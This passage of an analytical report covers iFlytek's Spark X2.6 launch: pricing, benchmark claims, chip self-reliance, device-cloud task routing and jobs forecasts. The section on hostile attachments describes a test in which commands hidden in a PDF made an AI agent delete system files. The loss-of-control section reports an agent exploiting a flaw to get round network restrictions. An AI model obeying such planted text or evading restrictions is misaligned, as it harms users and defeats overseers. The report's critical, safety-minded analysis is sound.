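| 63% | 0.63 × 0.08 = 0.050 yuan | 0.37 × 0.90 = 0.333 yuan | 0.383 yuan |
| 95.7% | 0.957 × 0.08 = 0.077 yuan | 0.043 × 0.90 = 0.039 yuan | 0.115 yuan |

The average price of input falls by 70 per cent. A job in which an agent reads 10 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost about 1.5 yuan instead of 4.2, with output priced at 3.6 yuan per million tokens. Someone who asks short, unrelated questions would save much less, because little of the input repeats.

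These are promotional prices. 吕 noted that iFlytek was charging 60 per cent of the full price for a limited time, which makes the full input price 1.5 yuan. 吕 also calculated X2.5's full output price from a 70 per cent discount and got about 12 yuan, double that of X2.6. However, LLM Reference recorded X2.5's launch prices as 1.6 yuan for input, 0.24 for cached input and 6 for output, and its current prices are 60 per cent of those. The full output price has therefore probably not changed. The main reduction is in cached input, from 0.24 to about 0.13 yuan, as one would expect if the new cache works.

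The fact that iFlytek charges low prices does not prove that its costs are low. Excluding one-off items, the company lost 763 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, while its research spending rose by a fifth to 3.85 billion yuan.

### First place in two coding tests

ITHome reported that X2.6 ranked first on two coding benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Bench Multilingual. Both give a model real software projects with a bug to fix or a feature to add, then run tests on the changed code. ITHome did not give the scores or name the rivals or the tester. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company has run either benchmark on X2.6.

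Other developers' results show how high the bar was. In the model description *Kimi K2.6*, published in April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot listed these scores:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-Bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 76.9 |

X2.6 would have needed scores above 58.6 and 77.8 even to lead the field in April, and stronger models came out before October. iFlytek claimed only that X2.6 was "comparable to leading industry systems" on several benchmarks, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). A company with the world's best coding model would be expected to make a stronger claim. First place more likely refers to a selected group, perhaps of similarly priced models, since ITHome compares X2.6's prices with those of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

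iFlytek's results for a smaller model give another reason for caution. In the table published with *spark x2.5 4b*, the model scores 44.4 on SWE-Bench Pro but only 41.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, an older and generally easier test. Every other model in the table with both scores did better on Verified. iFlytek may have tested the two under different conditions, or its training may have fitted the Pro tasks unusually well.

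Liu told the festival audience that Spark performs better in use at state-owned enterprises, schools, hospitals and courts than its benchmark scores suggest. This could well be true, because iFlytek has spent years adapting its models to these fields and general tests do not measure that work. But he gave no figures to compare Spark's performance in use with its scores. In April 2024 the company had told investors it would prove its progress on neutral international test sets, which outsiders could check.

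Sales are some evidence that the large models are useful. Lü reported that revenue from access to them grew by 263 per cent in 2025, to 385 million yuan, and by about 70 per cent in the first half of 2026.

### What Liu means by full-stack self-reliance

iFlytek had used the phrase full-stack self-reliance (全栈自主可控) for years before a reporter asked Liu to define it after the 2026 keynote. Blue Whale News' *科大讯飞刘庆峰* (2026) published his answer, which has four parts:

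1. The computing power is Chinese, for training as well as inference.
2. The company masters all the algorithms itself and can keep improving them.
3. It obtains and cleans its own data and does not simply distil, that is, train on the answers of somebody else's model.
4. It can develop hardware and software together for particular uses.

The third part touches an old sore point, since in 2023 some users suspected that Spark had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

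Liu puts most weight on training. He said on stage that real control comes "only by truly training your own model on domestic compute", according to 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026). In the interview he argued that a company that trains on Nvidia and uses Chinese chips only for inference cannot continue development once the supply of Nvidia chips stops. He added that if nobody trains on Chinese chips, the software for doing so will never mature.

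The second reason is stronger. Liu complained that developers using Chinese chips share very few operators and training methods, so iFlytek has to build everything itself. The first reason holds for future models, but after a cut-off a company's finished models would still run on Chinese chips, and it could adapt openly published ones. That may be enough for a hospital or ministry that only wants a working system.

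His definition also begins with the finished chip and leaves out the equipment needed to make it, which the American controls of October 2022 also cover. iFlytek has at least reduced its dependence on Huawei. 界面 reported that the company had adapted its training software to the MLU590 from Cambricon and the BW1000 from Hygon, two other Chinese chip designers.

Abroad, Liu describes the system more flexibly. In an interview for China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), he presented its ability to train on both Nvidia's and Chinese platforms as an advantage.

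### Other developers and the two-year forecast

iFlytek called X1 the only reasoning model on an all-Chinese platform when it launched in January 2025, and ITHome wrote that for three years Spark had been the only mainstream model trained on Chinese chips from start to finish. Huawei is an obvious exception. In May 2025 its researchers described how they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on Ascend chips.

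By October 2026 the claim was out of date. ITHome pointed out that the delivery company Meituan had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips, more than three times the size of X2.6. Global Times cited Chinese reports that a team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute had used Huawei's Ascend 910C for the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is a smaller achievement than Meituan's, because post-training refines an existing model and needs far less computing power than building one.

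Liu Qingfeng told reporters that he did not want iFlytek to be the only company training on domestic compute and hoped others would join so that they could share the work. The Global Times article also cites an industry analyst, Liu Dingding, who said that tighter American export controls were making domestic compute more important, and that closer work between model developers and Chinese chipmakers was pushing China's AI ecosystem from "usable" to "practical". The article later calls the analyst simply "Liu", so these remarks could be mistaken for Liu Qingfeng's.

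Liu Qingfeng said in the interview that Chinese computing power was nearly two generations behind the world's best, with an especially large gap in memory bandwidth. He expected China to catch up within two years, by October 2028.

Liu's own earlier statements give little reason to expect Chinese chips to catch up with Nvidia's by 2028. In August 2023 he said that Huawei had matched Nvidia's A100, but Nvidia was already selling the next generation, the H100, which put China about one generation behind. By his account the gap has since widened to nearly two generations. To close it by 2028, Chinese chipmakers would have to make up that difference and also match whatever Nvidia releases in the meantime. Liu did not say whether he meant single chips or whole clusters. Clusters would be easier to match, because a builder can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, although this uses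 more electricity. He also mentioned work on combining quantum computing with AI training, which he thought might multiply computing power ten thousand times, but he set no date for it.

### Developers, downloads and a "second option"

The developer figures rose again in both years. In November 2025 Pandaily put the Spark developer community at more than 2 million. In October 2026 iFlytek counted 3.219 million large-model developers, up 111 per cent in a year according to ITHome. That implies a starting point of about 1.53 million, while growth from more than 2 million would be 61 per cent at most. The company may have changed its definition, or the two figures may cover different groups.

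The iFlytek Open Platform had more than 11.85 million developers by the 2026 keynote, up from 7.02 million in June 2024. In his China Daily interview, Liu said 600,000 developers were outside China, up from just over 400,000 in June 2024, but their share of the total fell from nearly 6 per cent to about 5 per cent.

iFlytek also reported 2.56 million downloads of X2.5-4B, the small model it had published in September for use on people's own devices, and said this placed it among the top four of its kind worldwide. The reports do not name the ranking. Downloads also include repeated and automated ones, so the number of users must be lower. Global Times wrote that iFlytek had made X2.6 itself openly available, but other reports mention only the small version.

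These figures support iFlytek's offer to give the world a "second choice". Liu Cong, the head of its research institute, used that phrase in July 2025, and Liu Qingfeng made the same offer on stage in 2026, based on Chinese computing power. He told China Daily that 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and that more than half of them worked with iFlytek on AI. He conceded that the United States still led in computing infrastructure and in pushing models to their limits, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had considerable influence abroad. He said foreign partners chose iFlytek because they could see its systems working in Chinese schools and clinics.

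In the Blue Whale News interview, Liu said the multilingual model serves essential public services and strategic fields abroad and matters to China's future strategic influence. A government that buys it gains a second supplier and some bargaining power. But it does not gain self-reliance by Liu's four-part definition, because the chips, algorithms and training data would all come from China.

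## 2026: data security, loss of control and jobs

The first question Liu raised in the 2026 keynote was how a large model can be cheap and still offer *anquan* (安全). The word mainly meant data security this time, whereas in 2023, after the complaint about Mao on a learning device, it had meant acceptable content. In an interview with Blue Whale News after the speech, Liu gave the example of an agent that handles email and also reads the attachments, which may hold trade secrets or unpublished research. People are afraid to send all that to a model in a distant data centre.

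Running a model on the user's own computer would solve both problems, because the data stay there and nobody pays for tokens. But a model small enough to run there cannot do everything.

### How the small model divides the work

Spark X2.6 consists of two models, a large one in the cloud and X2.6-4B, an on-device model with 4 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the small model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The cloud model is about 73 times larger.

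The small model first assesses how hard each task is, what it can do itself and how sensitive the data are, 澎湃新闻 reported. It then does the task locally, sends it to the cloud or shares it with the cloud model. In a shared task, either the cloud model gives guidance and the small model does the work, or each does a part.

To choose well, the small model needs information about its limits, which comes from the larger one. 钛媒体's *科大讯飞刘庆峰：讯飞星火X2.6全国产算力训练，押注端侧模型"绕开"封锁* quotes Liu as saying that the cloud model evaluates whether the small model's work is good enough and identifies what it can't do. iFlytek trained the two together for the first time. Liu concluded that companies with only a small model will probably not be competitive. They could rent another company's large model for the evaluation, but they would then depend on that company.

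The small model also suits a company short of advanced chips. Liu said that China has enough computing power to train models of this size, so iFlytek can compete with foreign developers on equal terms. It already faces heavy competition. ITHome noted that Google, Xiaomi and the start-up Recursive all released small models in the week of the festival.

On stage, iFlytek demonstrated a task that stayed on the device and one that did not. In the first, the small model worked offline, searching the emails and weekly reports of an imaginary robot company. It found that different teams were pursuing the same customer and provided links to the messages that showed this.

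The second task was the review of a purchasing contract:

1. The small model decided that it needed help from the cloud.
2. It removed the sensitive details on the local machine.
3. The user checked the result and agreed to send it.
4. The cloud model reviewed the text and looked up outside information.
5. The local machine put the missing details back and produced a Word file with tracked changes and notes on the risks.

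ITHome found this more persuasive than any benchmark score because the company's most sensitive details never left the device, but that is true only of the details the small model flagged as sensitive. The rest of the contract did go to the cloud, and an unusual technical specification or delivery date can identify a buyer even when the name is removed. Removing more also makes the review worse, because the cloud model cannot assess whether a price is too high without the price. iFlytek has given no figure for how often the small model misses sensitive details, so protection depends heavily on how carefully the user reads the text before agreeing.

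### The 60/30/10 forecast

Liu said on stage that this design could in future handle 60 per cent of applications locally and 30 per cent jointly, leaving 10 per cent to the cloud. He worded this as a hope (有望实现), according to *通过端云一体化来解决大模型安全性与性价比之间的矛盾* (财联社, 2026). ITHome reported that jointly handled tasks would save "5 times or more" in token costs, which presumably means that each would cost a fifth as much or less.

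If all tasks are the same size, the forecast implies the following bill:

| Where the task runs | Share of tasks | Cost compared with the cloud | Share of the all-cloud bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| Shared | 30% | one fifth | 6% |
| In the cloud | 10% | full | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

That would be a saving of 84 per cent. iFlytek reports a saving of only 44 per cent in tokens for WinWork, its new platform of "digital workers" for companies, which uses the same pair of models.

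Both figures can be right because tasks differ in size. The small model handles the short, easy ones, and the cloud handles the long ones. If a cloud task used ten times as many tokens as a local or shared one, the 60/30/10 split would save 44 per cent, the same as the WinWork figure. The match is a coincidence of round numbers, but the example shows that the share of tasks reveals little about the bill. Local work also costs money because the customer has to buy a machine that can run the model. iFlytek launched a laptop and an office workstation for this purpose at the same festival.

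The small model can complete 41.9 per cent of agent tasks. 钛媒体 gives 60 per cent as the company's next target, so the forecast for local work is also iFlytek's own development goal. *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷* (Tang, 2026) reports that Liu put the industry average at 12.8 per cent on stage. Progress has been fast if that comparison is fair, but the reports do not name the test or the models behind the average.

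The two percentages may not measure the same thing. The 41.9 per cent refers to agent tasks, many of them long and complicated, while the forecast refers to applications in general, which would include summarising an email or correcting a paragraph. A small model could reach 60 per cent of those applications much sooner.

### Routing errors and hostile attachments

iFlytek says the small model now chooses the right route in 96.1 per cent of cases. That leaves 39 errors in every 1,000 tasks, or about two a day for somebody who gives an agent 50 tasks.

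Most kinds of error do not endanger data. The user gets a poor answer if the small model keeps a task that is too hard for it, and pays for tokens unnecessarily if it sends a harmless task to the cloud. Sensitive data leave the device only when the model sends confidential material to the cloud without removing the sensitive parts. If one error in 20 were of this kind, it would happen about twice in 1,000 tasks, which would be rare for one person but daily in a large company. iFlytek has not published a breakdown of the errors. It is also unclear whether the 96.1 per cent covers judgements about sensitive data, or mainly judgements about difficulty.

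The user's consent, as in the contract review, is the best protection against such an error if the software asks before every upload. X2.6 can also run entirely on the device. An organisation with very sensitive files could presumably forbid uploads and accept that the model will fail at more tasks.

Keeping data at home doesn't protect against instructions that an attacker hides in a document. Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, describe a controlled test published in 2024, in which the security researcher Jason Martin hid commands in a PDF file that made an AI with control of a computer delete system files. An agent that reads its owner's email is an obvious target, because anybody can send it an attachment. A small model may also be easier to fool than a large one. Wang and Wu recommend giving agents only the permissions a task requires, keeping backups and complete logs, and having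 an emergency stop.

### Liu on self-awareness and loss of control

In an interview with 每日经济新闻 on the day of the keynote, Liu discussed loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and cannot be stopped or corrected. He said that AI has no real self-awareness today and that nothing yet supports the fear of a "complete" loss of control, but he did not rule it out for the future. He argued that developers have no algorithm that could produce self-awareness, but that nobody can say whether it might emerge as models get larger.

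People also worry about AI that rewrites its own code. Liu replied that such systems follow a human instruction in a restricted environment, within limits that people set.

He was more concerned about misuse. Somebody could use a very strong model to break into computer systems or steal a bank's secrets if nothing restricts how people use it, so governance has to keep up. This is the strongest part of his argument. The newspaper pointed to two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used on web servers worldwide. Security researchers had just shown that these flaws could be exploited with the help of AI, which attackers can use too.

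His argument about self-awareness is weaker, because loss of control does not require it. An agent needs a goal, some skill and access to the right systems. If a restriction blocks its goal, getting round it is another step in the task, and the agent can take that step without self-awareness, just as a chess program can defend its king.

People also do not always set the limits of what an AI system can do. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills in what it believes is a closed simulation, but a set-up mistake has left the agent connected to the internet. The agent could then break into real systems while following its instructions. An agent may also get past a limit that does exist. Three weeks before Liu's interview, Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* that OpenAI had paused the training of its newest model because an agent had exploited a flaw to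 get round network restrictions and reach an outside chatbot.

The Chinese newspaper called such events loss of control (失控) in its headline. Liu could answer that this one was not "complete", since OpenAI found out and was able to pause the training, and in that narrow sense he is right about the present. But the agent did not need self-awareness to get past the restriction, so AI's lack of self-awareness is a poor reason to expect control to last.

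Liu told the newspaper that training methods had seen no major breakthrough in the past year, and that models had improved mainly through size and more high-quality data. He also said that nobody had expected AI to solve hundreds of mathematical research problems so soon. If scale alone can produce abilities that surprise the industry, the lack of a known algorithm for a dangerous behaviour is weak evidence that models won't develop it.

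### Chinese views that give control more weight

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, takes almost the opposite view. At the World Peace Forum in July 2026, he said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction "has always existed", according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (Guancha, 2026). His reason, which does not depend on AI being self-aware, was that people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses.

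In Zeng's view, people begin to lose control of AI when they hand over their responsibility, and this starts with agents. He said that nobody can build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them. This rule is too strict for daily life, since even a spam filter makes decisions, but it is more useful where a mistake could do serious harm. Applied to X2.6, it would mean that the small model may suggest sending a confidential file to the cloud, but a person must decide.

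The Chinese authorities also treat loss of control as a policy matter. According to Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, names both loss of control and harm by malicious users. He was speaking in an interview published by 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. Naming loss of control as a risk means that governance should not wait until the first complete loss of control, though it does not rank the risk above unemployment.

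Miailhe rejects the choice between distant and immediate dangers, saying that humanity's survival and people's monthly income are now problems at the same time. He cited estimates by leading AI researchers of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and pointed out that aviation and the drug industry accept only risks far below 1 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the 20 per cent is expert judgement while aircraft risks are measured, but even a much lower figure would be unacceptable in those industries.

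### The jobs forecast

Liu called unemployment more urgent than loss of control. He estimated that within five years, or ten at most, 10 to 20 per cent of people may be able to produce everything society now needs, and the rest would have to find another role.

If he meant 10 to 20 per cent of today's workforce, output per worker would have to rise five- to tenfold. A fivefold rise over ten years requires growth of 17 per cent a year, and a tenfold rise over five years requires 58 per cent. Output per worker in China has recently grown by around 5 per cent a year. The forecast could therefore come true only if productivity grew much faster than it has and robots could do most physical work.

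iFlytek's own products are still far from such gains. The company says its legal assistant makes handling a case at least 45 per cent more efficient. The same work would then take about 31 per cent fewer hours, while Liu's forecast implies 80 to 90 per cent fewer across the whole economy. Reports on the launch also cite a McKinsey study in which AI made 80 per cent of individuals more efficient but only 6 per cent of companies saw a marked effect on their business. Organisations change slowly, which is why iFlytek developed WinWork. The platform offers more than 80 kinds of digital worker, for jobs such as checking contracts and finding suppliers. Liu is warning of a problem that his company hopes to earn money from, though the company presents these programs as a team for each employee.

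His case for preparing early does not depend on the exact percentage, because a much smaller loss of jobs would still be serious. In the interview he proposed a basic safety net, which he had made his "number one proposal" at that year's Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body. He also suggested cutting the working week from five days to three and the working day from eight hours to four, so that more people keep a job and a sense of achievement. He thought society could also pay people for activities that do not count as work today, such as exercising daily or singing well.

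By his own figures, the shorter week would help but still leave at least a third of the workforce without a job. Three days of four hours make 12 hours instead of 40, so the same amount of work would employ 3.3 times as many people. If 10 to 20 per cent of the workforce can do everything full time, 33 to 67 per cent could have a job on the new hours. They would need a much higher hourly wage to earn a living.

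Liu did not explain in the interview who would pay. Wang and Wu, of Boston University's Global Development Policy Center, address this question. China's pension insurance depends on contributions from wages, so it comes under strain if profits grow much faster than payrolls. They suggest studying a special levy on companies that replace workers with AI on a large scale, based on profits, value added and changes in the wage bill. They argue against basing it simply on the number of agents a company has, and say it should reward firms that retrain people or create jobs.

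Other employers are hoping retraining will help. Xu Ran, chief executive of JD.com, an online retailer with more than 900,000 employees, said in November that the company is retraining call-centre staff as AI trainers and preparing others to fly drones (Lai, 2026, *AI，让人类更轻松更安全*). The company also designs its delivery vehicles in modules so that couriers can learn to monitor and repair them. Retraining works as long as there are enough new jobs. One job monitoring ten vehicles does not make up for the loss of ten couriers' jobs, and Liu's remedies are meant for that shortfall.

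The government wants to slow the change as well as adapt to it. On 23 October, the day after the interview, the State Council's General Office published guidance on employment and AI. It calls for caution about how widely and quickly AI is introduced in labour-intensive industries, to limit the impact on workers. If officials follow it, Liu's five to ten years will probably become longer.

Liu thinks the way China governs society may give it the best chance in the world of solving the problem. Wang and Wu cite less encouraging figures. In August 2026, high-technology manufacturing output was 16.7 per cent higher than a year before, but retail sales had grown by only 0.4 per cent. Production was far outpacing household purchases, and mass unemployment would worsen that imbalance.

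### Jobs as part of AI governance

Wang and Wu agree with Liu that worker protection belongs at the centre of AI governance. They criticise an agreement that six American technology companies signed in September 2026, which provides for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The agreement deals mainly with cyber and biological risks and leaves out jobs and the distribution of income.

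However, they do not rank one problem above the other. Their first proposal would keep AI from acting on its own in medicine, finance, aviation and other critical fields unless experts have tested it thoroughly and a person can take over. This measure against loss of control would also preserve skilled jobs.

Liu's own forecast supports treating job losses and loss of control together. If AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an economy, it would operate factories, payment systems and power grids. Any failure of control would then do far more damage than it could today, and fewer people would know how to run these systems by hand. Loss of control would therefore become more urgent as AI took over more jobs.

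### Review and traceability

Liu came closer to this position in an article for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in early November. In *在自主可控的技术底座上持续创新，推动安全可信AI应用* (Liu, 2026), he argues that when developers design a product, they should decide which data the AI may use, which actions a user must confirm, which judgements a professional must review, and how to trace the cause when something goes wrong. He uses *anquan* more broadly here than in the keynote, also including stable systems and reliable grounds for a decision.

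Liu's example is iFlytek's medical assistant, which doctors use in more than 800 Chinese counties and districts. It suggests diagnoses and warns of risks, but the doctor makes the final decision. WinWork follows the same principle. In a demonstration at the festival, digital workers investigated an unreliable supplier, and people approved the important steps.

These rules would also help against loss of control, although Liu does not present them that way. An agent that must ask before it deletes a file or transfers money can do less harm if it has misunderstood its task, whether or not it is self-aware. People can use logs to find the mistake and correct the system.

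The reviewer is the weak point. Wang and Wu write that a reviewer must be able to judge independently and take over, and that merely clicking "confirm" on a screen is not an effective review. A busy village doctor may accept a suggestion without much thought, especially if the previous hundred were correct. Reviewers also need entry-level work to learn their profession, but companies that use AI for routine work hire fewer beginners. Wang and Wu therefore want employers to keep entry-level posts open and to have staff in critical jobs practise regularly without AI.
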